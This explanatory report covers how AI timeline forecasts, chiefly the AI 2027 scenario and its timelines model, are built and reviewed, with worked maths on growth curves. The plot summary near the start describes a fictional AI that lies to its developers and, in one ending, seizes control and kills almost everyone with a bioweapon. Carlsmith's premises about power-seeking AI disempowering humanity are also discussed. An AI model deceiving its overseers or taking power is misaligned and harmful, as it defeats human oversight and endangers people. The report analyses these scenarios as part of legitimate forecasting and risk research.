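# Reviews of AI timeline forecasts: how detailed scenarios are tested and which assumptions decide the result

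## What a scenario forecast claims and what a review can test

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Forecasters make these estimates by surveying experts, running prediction markets, projecting trends in computing power and writing scenarios, and their results differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, puts the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-based models in the 2030s. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and RAND staff checked it. In the latest large expert survey the report cites, the date depends heavily on the milestone,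 with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A scenario forecast is a detailed, dated story of one plausible way AI could develop, usually supported by quantitative models. A timelines model turns assumptions about AI progress into a probability distribution over arrival dates. Most readers encounter the story, while most technical reviewers examine the model in detail, which is less closely connected to the story than it appears.

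### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might reach and pass human ability, starting in mid-2025 and going month by month through the decisive year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who works with a small team called the AI Futures Project. The group published the scenario on 3 April 2025 and said its goal was predictive accuracy, not advice. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next, and when they reached an ending they discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

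The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 OpenBrain's model Agent-1 helps its researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster than they could without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, and China steals it in February. Agent-3 follows in March. It is a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineers, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and progress is about 50 times as fast. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives by the end of the year. Along the way researchers discover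 that their AI has been lying to them, and a committee of company and government officials must choose between racing ahead and slowing down. If they race, the AI takes effective control and kills almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. If they slow down, OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning people can monitor, and a small committee ends up with an obedient superintelligence and enormous power.

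In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said the team tried to state what it thought most likely on the main points and then filled in details it knew to be individually improbable. Always choosing the most likely next event would not have worked either. Lifland's example is a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. Over 24 months, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a scenario with no such events is more likely to be wrong than right. Showing that one episode is improbable is therefore only weak evidence against a scenario. A stronger review would challenge the general course of events.

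The story comes with five research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, the goals of AI systems, and security. (Takeoff is the period from automated AI research to AI far beyond human ability.) Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the drafts to make them livelier, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Lifland gave AXRP a more modest account. He said the team finished much of the computing forecast early and used its numbers in the story, and that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise, he said, the timelines and takeoff supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning, partly because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

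A serious bug in the timelines code would invalidate a published argument for the forecast's date, but the date did not come from that code. Code that is free of bugs would not show that the scenario is right either.

### The story's date, the most likely year and the median

Readers have interpreted the date in the title *AI 2027* in three ways: as the date of events in the story, as the forecasters' most likely year (the mode), or as their median, the point by which they give a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been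 2027 when the writing of the scenario began.

An invented forecast shows how the mode and the median come apart.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 11% | 53% |
| 2030 | 9% | 62% |
| 2031 | 7% | 69% |
| 2032 | 6% | 75% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2040, or never | 10% | 100% |

In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 72% chance of no arrival by the end of it. The cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2029, around September if the probability is spread evenly over the year. AI forecasts tend to have this shape, called right-skewed, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can be delayed indefinitely. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* includes a real example, a forecast for the superhuman coder with a central date of 2030 and a range from 2026 to beyond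 2050.

Suppose 2026 passes and the predicted AI has not arrived. The forecaster removes that row and scales up the remaining probabilities. The mode is still 2027, and the median moves six months later, to about March 2030. A journalist who compares the old mode with the new median will report a slip of about three years. The AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers made roughly this mistake by comparing its old most likely year with a new model's result.

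That result was also a fourth kind of number, the date a model gives when every input is set to its median. It can differ widely from the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and ranks the results. Forecasters' personal estimates also differ, because they adjust for things their models leave out. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the two versions of the published model had medians of 2027 and 2028.

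### AI 2040

The group's next large scenario, *AI 2040*, makes a different sort of claim because it describes what Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) think governments should do. It was published on 9 July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, slow AI development, open AI research to inspection, and delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called it a wish list and a road map.

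The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* still includes a forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. Its introduction adds that adopting the plan is a recommendation, while the effects that follow are predictions. A reviewer should assess these separately. Events can test the 2030 date only if the governments make no such deal, and the predicted effects only if they do. The plan should be judged on whether it is wise and feasible, and critics have questioned its politics in particular.

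### The chain of assumptions

Both scenarios rest on the same sequence. Factories produce AI chips, and companies combine the chips with better software to train more capable systems. Once these systems are capable enough, they take over AI research, which speeds up the research and raises capability further. The consequences then reach everyone else. An error in an early step carries through to later ones, and reviewers have different tools for testing each step.

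**Chip output** is the AI computing capacity that factories make in a period, as distinct from the stock already installed. Forecasters count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A reviewer can check a forecast of chip output against data such as manufacturers' sales and companies' spending, and can also redo the arithmetic. Kokotajlo and colleagues give OpenBrain 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and say its new datacentres could train a model with 10²⁸ operations in 150 days. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, 2.5 million chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 150 days, which is consistent with their claim. They also say that 10²⁸ operations is a thousand times the computation behind GPT-4, but their own figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, makes the ratio 500.

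**Effective compute** is physical computation multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. For example, ten times the computation with software three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. Lifland told AXRP that the team generally plots progress against the logarithm of effective compute instead of calendar time. Progress per year would slow because spending on chips and researchers cannot keep growing at its present rate, but automated research would speed it up.

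A reviewer can dispute the value of a single parameter. For example, a critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* called it implausible to assume that computation and algorithms each keep improving exponentially after 2028, at half the earlier rate. A reviewer can enter a lower rate and see whether the forecast date changes.

**Capability** is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour, however long the AI itself takes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements.

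METR's definition uses task lengths from people who finished the task, as Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, pointed out when he interviewed Lifland. If one person in 10,000 can do certain tasks in an hour and an AI succeeds at them 30% of the time, the AI's 50% horizon on those tasks is below an hour, even though almost every human does worse. Lifland's models also require the AI to be at least as efficient as a human, a condition that METR does not state explicitly.

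One method in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement of April 2025, extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Another starts from the predicted date when AI will have mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for the abilities still missing. The choice between them is a structural assumption, which concerns the form of a model rather than the value of a number in it. The shape of the growth curve is also a structural assumption, and Lifland named it as one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an automated coder has to be. The group's later forecasts define an automated coder as an AI that can take over the coding work of an AI company, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that time horizons are now used to set how much effective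 compute this milestone requires.

The models represent **automated research** as a research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI assistance than without it. An accountant who closes the books in ten days unaided and in five with new software has a speed-up of two. In *AI 2027*, the factor of four in March 2027 applies only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past progress to algorithms and half to more computation. Making the algorithmic half four times faster and leaving the other half unchanged gives an overall speed-up of 2.5 (0.5 × 4 + 0.5), which they call "roughly 2x".

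In the scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. They yield only a fourfold speed-up because research needs more than code, and experiments still have to wait for chips. A reviewer can measure the speed-up from today's tools by timing people with and without them. Whether bottlenecks will limit the gains this way in 2027 is a structural question and harder to settle.

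**Takeoff** then follows from the feedback. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario, the speed-up rises from 4 at the superhuman coder to 25 at the superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 at superintelligence, all within 2027. No one has observed these stages, so a reviewer has little data to test them against and mostly examines the equations and the code, checking whether the program does what the text describes and whether it gives the same answer when someone else runs it.

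Claims about **effects on the world** come last, and here a review examines premises about governments, companies and the public. Some of these claims have dates. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the American stock market rises 30% in 2026 and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington late that year. Anyone can check these predictions, and the scenario's benchmark results for mid-2025, long before the larger claims can be tested.

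The basic tool for testing the model as a whole is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs or structure to see how far the output moves. When you plan a drive to the airport, doubling the time for traffic from 30 minutes to an hour could make you miss a flight, while doubling the minute it takes to lock the door changes nothing, so the traffic is worth checking. Taking the train instead would be a change of structure. The AI Futures Project did some of this analysis itself, in an appendix to its timelines supplement on how much depends on superexponential growth, meaning growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to do it routinely, along with adversarial checks of core assumptions and comparison with outcomes, as in climate modelling.

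But changing one input at a time can mislead. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors see the date of full coding automation and the speed of takeoff as closely correlated. If coding is fully automated within a year, it evidently took little extra computation and algorithmic progress, and the remaining steps probably take little too. A reviewer who delays full coding automation to 2035 but keeps a one-year takeoff is testing a combination that the authors would consider unlikely.

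## Who reviews these forecasts and how the reviews are run

Reviews of AI forecasts range from commissioned panels to unpaid work by people who distrust the numbers. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran a panel under a $231,000 contract. A physicist who writes as titotal audited the timelines model behind *AI 2027* without pay, and its authors later awarded titotal $500. A review's findings depend a good deal on its procedure. For example, people answering a questionnaire will not find a bug in code they haven't seen.

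### Panels of forecasters

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and is not a timelines model. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand what power would let them do. He split the argument that such systems will cause a catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. This gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Only the first premise is about dates, but the review is a good example of how a panel handles a long chain of assumptions.

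Good Judgment works with superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions. In September 2022, 21 of them, 10 with expertise in AI and 11 without, each completed a questionnaire alone, similar to the one Carlsmith's earlier reviewers had completed. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and more superforecasters could join, and it collected final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) compared the final medians with his own numbers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The two middle columns below show each group's median September answers, excluding the few replies that were not single numbers.

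| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | AI experts, alone | Non-experts, alone | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 89.5% | 82% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 65% | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 40% | 25% |
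| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 15% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 20% | 96.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.15% | 0.35% | 1% |

The panel was more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI would come, that people would want to build it and that safe versions would be hard to make. It disagreed with him about what would happen next, especially about whether AI systems could take power from everyone. A single overall probability would not have shown where their views differed.

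The AI experts were more pessimistic than the other group about building safe systems, but less worried that unsafe ones would do enormous damage. The groups disagreed most about the last premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question that forecasting skill does not settle. With only 10 or 11 people in each group, these gaps are not strong evidence of what experts in general think. Individual answers on the trillion-dollar premise ranged from 0.001% to 100%.

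People answering a questionnaire may also interpret the same question differently. One expert gave two complete sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets. Another put the overall risk at 15%, although their answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.4%. The panel gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's powerful systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then (12% by 2043 and 60% by 2100). Both estimates could be right because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith was not sure that the difference was large enough to explain the gap.

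Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, paid for the review. It took over the project from the FTX Future Fund when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. There is no sign that the funding led to a favourable result, since the panel's overall estimate was a fifth of Carlsmith's. He changed his mind only a little, because the written arguments had not persuaded him, he had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers, and he did not know how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future.

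His last reason is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with subject experts in a separate tournament held in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to defer to either. It is also unclear how much discussion happens in such exercises. A participant in the tournament commented under Carlsmith's article that their subgroup had barely argued.

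### Parallel forecasts with the authors' model

FutureSearch, another forecasting company, reviewed the *AI 2027* timelines model by using it. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland explained their models to its forecasters in Berkeley, and the forecasters then produced their own versions. They adopted the method that starts from RE-Bench. Each forecaster estimates how many months AI would need to gain each missing ability at the 2024 pace of progress. The model adds these estimates and shortens the total to account for AI speeding up its own development.

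The AI Futures Project published these median estimates, in months, from Lifland, from his co-author Nikola Jurkovic and from two FutureSearch forecasters.

| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
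| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The FutureSearch column adds up to about 75 months, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. Medians of skewed distributions do not add exactly, so the totals show only the rough size of the disagreement. Within the model, FutureSearch's median date for the superhuman coder was 2032, Lifland's was 2028, and Jurkovic's was 2027.

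This procedure is good at showing where forecasters disagree. FutureSearch expected less delay than the other two from long tasks, one of the gaps with the best data. About two thirds of its difference from Lifland comes from feedback and unforeseen problems, where everyone was mostly guessing. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's own account, explains the guesses. AI systems learn from signals such as automatic tests that show whether code works. If a job takes a person six months, and producing or checking a training example takes people just as long, it is hard to see how anyone could train an AI to do the job much faster. FutureSearch also expected the price of running AI models to fall about tenfold a year, while it understood the authors to be assuming about fiftyfold.

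The weakness is that all the forecasters share the same model structure. FutureSearch called the method "clever" and accepted the authors' RE-Bench forecast as a rough point of agreement, so it did not independently check the first half of the calculation. It also tested assumptions with the authors' code. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project disclosed a bug in that code which exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and shifted the model's median by about nine months. FutureSearch does not mention the bug in its account of the disagreement. Forecasters who put different numbers into the same program can get results that differ by years but contain the same error.

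FutureSearch could account for considerations the model left out only by adjusting the model's output. Its forecasters added almost two years, which moved their median from January 2032 to November 2033. Lifland and Jurkovic adjusted their own dates in the same way, making them a year or two later. In April 2026, FutureSearch moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031.

FutureSearch's forecasters chose their numbers independently, but they did not judge the model from outside. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits the company with "independent forecasting", while FutureSearch describes itself as a co-author of the timelines supplement. Lifland reviewed FutureSearch's article about the disagreement before it was published. In a reply quoted in *Comments on AI 2027*, he pointed out that the FutureSearch forecasters did not write the scenario itself.

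### Readers before publication

The AI Futures Project reports that hundreds of people reviewed the text of *AI 2027* before it came out. It names about 80 of them on its website, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the sceptic Gary Marcus and Carlsmith. These reviewers can catch an implausible episode or an argument that an expert would reject while the authors can still change the draft.

A list of readers' names does not show outsiders who read which parts, what anyone objected to or whether the authors took the advice, and a named reader may disagree with most of the scenario. Readers can also review the story without opening the simulation behind it. One determined outsider found errors in the timelines model after it was published.

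### Outside audits, bounties and paid critics

The authors invited such criticism and offered $100 for finding an error. They offered at least $250 for changing their minds about an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. They also offered to bet against people who disagreed with them.

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines supplement and its code, questioning the model's growth curve and its treatment of automated research, among other things. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal for working through the mathematics, giving the authors a chance to respond and sharing the code for the graphs.

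Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several mistakes. A graph the team had publicised did not represent a typical run of the model, one argument for accelerating growth did not hold up, and the forecasts for RE-Bench were inconsistent with the trend in time horizons. The team awarded titotal $500. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the group's overall median, but later added that the resulting changes plausibly would.

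This kind of review went deeper than any other described here, and it was possible because the code was public. But public code does not guarantee a good audit. A writer on AI governance had already experimented with the same program and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious. That writer later admitted to missing how strange the curve was, along with several other problems that titotal found.

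An auditor also needs the model to stay the same during the review. Lifland released an improved version in May 2025 without announcing it, for which he apologised. Part of the critique by titotal, an unpaid reviewer, mostly concerned the original version, and Lifland said the team would probably not get round to answering it.

Unpaid reviewers also choose their own subjects, and they tend to pick famous forecasts. The reviewer titotal explained that the original plan was to dismiss *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but the scenario kept spreading and a video about it got millions of views. A less popular forecast with worse errors might never get such a review. Even titotal's review covered only the timelines supplement, not the chip forecast or the politics.

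The bounties probably did little to change that. A few hundred dollars is poor pay for weeks of technical work, so a bounty works better as a public admission that the critic was right. The authors also decide what counts as an error and whether they have changed their minds. A fee agreed in advance avoids this problem because the critic gets paid whether or not the authors are convinced, though the authors still choose whom to pay. *AI 2040* had a paid critic, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had also been one of the named readers of *AI 2027*.

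### Public question series

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, turned parts of *AI 2027* into a series of questions about AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. Participants give each event a probability and can suggest more questions. The AI Futures team gave input on the questions.

A question series like this brings in people who would never read a 24-page supplement, and it produces forecasts that anyone can score later. It also separates the scenario's claims, so someone can predict both that AI will automate most coding and that the government will take little interest. But each question needs a clear answer by some date, which favours events that make the news over claims about an AI system's goals. A crowd probability of 10% also doesn't show which of the scenario's assumptions the crowd rejects, and people can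 take part without looking at the model.

### Money, questions and code

In these cases, a review's independence seems to depend less on who pays for it than on who chooses the questions. Open Philanthropy paid the superforecasters, and they still contradicted its analyst. But they spent their time on his six premises, and the form left little room for anyone who thought different premises would describe the problem better. FutureSearch also worked from a list of gaps it had not chosen. Only titotal chose the target, the method and the standard of proof, and that review raised the most serious objections to the model's structure.

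The reviewers also mostly know each other's work. Mowshowitz, Ngo, Jurkovic and FutureSearch forecaster Tolga Bilge are all listed as early readers of *AI 2027*. Familiarity makes criticism quicker and better informed, but it also means that an assumption widely shared among people who think about AGI could pass through several reviews unquestioned. Paying outsiders to examine the premises is one way to reduce that risk.

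### Whether to publish a flawed model

titotal's critique started an argument about whether the model should have been public at all. Lifland conceded that it was flawed but thought it was still the "least bad" timelines model available. Publishing it showed readers where the authors' numbers came from, allowed people like titotal to attack them and gave other forecasters something to improve. In his view nobody can forecast AGI from data alone, because the most important influences, such as AI automating its own development, have barely begun. A forecaster who leaves them out has also made a guess about them. And the main conclusion survived: the revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave a chance of roughly 25% to 40% that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027.

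Critics replied that being better than the alternatives was not enough. One commenter accused the forecasters of tuning the technical details to fit their intuitions. The commenter agreed that informed people's intuitions are evidence, but said they are a different kind of evidence from a straightforward extrapolation of a measured trend, which is what readers had thought the graphs showed. A forecaster might as well draw the curve by hand if small changes to the inputs change the answer a lot and the forecaster picks whichever inputs feel right.

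Lifland agreed that having so many adjustable numbers was a reason to distrust the forecast, and said he had probably fitted some of them to his beliefs unintentionally. But Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 in significant part because of the model, which would be odd if it only reflected what he already thought. Lifland added that the supplement prominently displayed FutureSearch's later forecast, so readers could see how much depended on judgment.

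Calling the model "least bad" only compares it with other models, so it can be true even if no existing model deserves much confidence. Critics objected that the presentation suggested more confidence than the evidence could support, and clearer labelling would fix that. Lifland considered adding a warning but worried that people outside his own community would then dismiss the forecast altogether, though he admitted that this might be a rationalisation. The AI Futures Project should have warned readers from the start that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", but it did not add that disclaimer until December 2025.

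Zvi Mowshowitz defended publishing the forecast and objected to the critique's tone. titotal had called the model "bad" in the title and "pretty bad" in the text, and Mowshowitz thought this language served to lower the status of *AI 2027* without adding anything to an otherwise excellent analysis. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, disagreed. He argued that the forecast's authors had already received plenty of private criticism and that titotal was writing for the wider public, many of whom read only titles. Mowshowitz's more substantial complaint was that titotal judged the forecast by the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI even if no model meets those standards.

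The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that people who warn about AI should submit their work to journals. Mowshowitz called this absurd, since a capable critic had just reviewed the work in public: "This is the peer! This is the review!" He has a point, because journal referees rarely rerun an author's code and might have missed the same errors. But referees review a paper before it comes out, while titotal's review appeared more than two months after publication. Many people who saw the video will never hear of it.

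That delay matters because, as titotal complained, some people were basing life decisions on a "shoddy" toy model. titotal advised making plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. In an essay on the practical value of flawed models, the governance writer who had experimented with the code replied that carrying on as normal is also a bet, based on a model of the future that nobody has written down or checked. The writer argues that most people are doing too little about AI, and that the common responses to short timelines, such as saving less or delaying children for a few years, are hedges with tolerable downsides. The writer adds that in government work there may be no plan that suits every timeline. Someone who expects AGI in three years should seek influence now, while someone who expects it in thirty should build expertise first, and a compromise between the two could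 work badly in either case.

The essay makes a good case for taking short timelines seriously. It gives much less support to this particular model, because the argument requires only a reasonable chance of AGI within a lifetime, which the writer says extreme uncertainty already implies. The model matters more to someone choosing between a three-year plan and a ten-year plan, who is relying on the dates themselves and would need to know how far they move when the growth curve changes.

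## The shape of the growth curve

The simpler of the two models in the timelines supplement to *AI 2027* consists mostly of a curve that extends METR's time-horizon trend. Much of titotal's critique concerns the shape of this curve, which can change the forecast date by years but is barely constrained by the data.

### The time-horizon model

The curve starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025 and whose 80% time horizon METR put at 15 minutes. It ends at the 80% time horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Jurkovic estimated at about 1.5 months and Lifland at about 10 years. The AI Futures Project counts only working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so these thresholds are about 250 and 20,000 hours.

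Lifland guessed that an AI that could reliably do real six-month tasks could automate large coding projects. He raised the threshold to 10 years because METR's test tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were often new to the code. Newcomers took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than people who knew it well. Jurkovic thought the same human data supported a lower threshold. By METR's measure, the people it tested had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might beat them at a lot of coding long before its horizon reached years. Neither forecaster was confident, and Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

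The next input is the doubling time. METR found that the horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the faster estimate is based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9.

If the doubling time stays constant, growth is exponential and makes a straight line on METR's logarithmic graph. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project's blog post about the method, calls such a line "a great place for a forecast to start". Lifland gave this curve a probability of 45%, and gave another 45% to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before.

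The program adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than the public ones METR tests. It then shortens the wait because AI helps with research, so even the "exponential" curve grows faster than exponentially. The calculations below leave out these adjustments to show the effect of the curve alone.

### How the horizon becomes infinite

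The supplement describes the superexponential curve only in words. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned the description into an equation. Let T₀ be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, here 0.1. The first doubling takes T₀, the next takes T₀(1 − α), the one after that takes T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is therefore a geometric series:

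t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + … + T₀(1 − α)^(n−1) = T₀ [1 − (1 − α)^n] / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

Each doubling multiplies the starting horizon H₀ by two, so H(t) = H₀ × 2^n, which is the same as:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the authors' central numbers, the formula becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), with t in months. After 4.5 months the bracket equals 0.9 and the horizon is 30 minutes, as it should be. The horizon is about five working years after 36 months and about nine million working years after 44 months. At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite.

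This happens because the doubling times of 4.5, 4.05, 3.645 months and so on never add up to more than 45 months. For any positive α, the curve becomes infinite at t = T₀/α, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold. The equation gives no meaningful horizon after that point, and when titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, he got a complex number.

The program stops when the horizon reaches the threshold, so the infinity doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. The bigger problem is how the approaching limit affects the dates before it. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or about 10 doublings, which take 45 months at a constant 4.5 months each. Lifland's 20,000 hours needs about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at the same rate. The table shows how these times change with α.

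| Each doubling takes | Months to 1.5 months of work | Months to 10 years of work | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 71 | 168 | never |
| The same time | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% less | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's 10-year threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. The higher threshold delays the forecast date by 28 months on the constant curve but by only 8 months on the superexponential curve, where it hardly makes the forecast more cautious. On the superexponential curve, cutting α from 10% to 5% delays Lifland's date by 14 months, nearly twice the effect of the difference in thresholds.

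The original program nevertheless fixed α at 10% in every superexponential run, and the supplement gave no reason for that figure. The program drew the first doubling time at random from a range, which also matters because every number in the table is proportional to it. But a reader could easily have assumed that the wide spread of simulated dates included uncertainty about α.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

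The program also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's estimate had clear error bars. A Reddit user tested how much this mattered by changing 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

This follows from the equation. A 15-nanosecond time horizon, at which an AI could barely do anything, is about 52 doublings below Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder. Those doublings would take nearly 20 years at a constant doubling time, but just under 45 months on the superexponential curve. That is only about eight months longer than the 37 months it takes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actual time horizon.

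The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, argues that the test changes the starting horizon but should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as the horizon gets longer, an AI with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time, which would shift the whole curve to the right. Under that rule, the first doubling in the 15-nanosecond case takes about 16 years, and the horizon takes about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

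That is a good answer to the absurd result, but it makes the starting point more important than it was in the original program. Suppose the true horizon in early 2025 was 7.5 minutes, half the program's starting value. In the original program, this delays Lifland's threshold by less than a month. If the curve moves to the right as the authors recommend, the delay is five months. They replied that uncertainty about the starting point was plausible but would not change the result much, and five months is small compared with the effect of α.

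### Why longer tasks might be easier to reach

The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether doublings get easier. The supplement's most concrete evidence was that the doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 3.5. titotal answered that this could be a temporary speed-up or a switch to a faster but constant rate. METR had itself warned that companies' new training methods for AI agents might give a one-time boost. The AI Futures Project agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence and said it relied more on conceptual arguments.

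Lifland agreed to remove one of those arguments, which appeared in a footnote, after titotal pointed out that it supports slower growth. The footnote had claimed that the trend would look more superexponential if it accounted for the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. According to rumour, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 seven months before its release, while xAI took about a month with Grok 3. But if companies now release models sooner, public models have been catching up with private ones, and the underlying technology has improved more slowly than the release dates suggest.

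The remaining argument is about skills. The forecasters think that for someone who can already do a one-month task, a two-month task is not much harder, while going from one day to two is a bigger step. With α at 10%, the step from one month to two takes about 63% as much progress as the step from one day to two. (titotal described the later step as "60% easier", but it's closer to 40%.) titotal doubted that the later steps are easier for people, and doubted it even more for language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples. An amateur might get through a week's work by copying code from tutorials, which are plentiful for short jobs, but a year-long project needs somebody with years of experience.

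In their reply, the authors explained why they expected the opposite. Long projects require planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills apply throughout a project and across different projects, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge, which an AI has to learn one by one. Lifland told AXRP that a similar intuition led Kokotajlo to his early date. When they started writing, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train it to do those.

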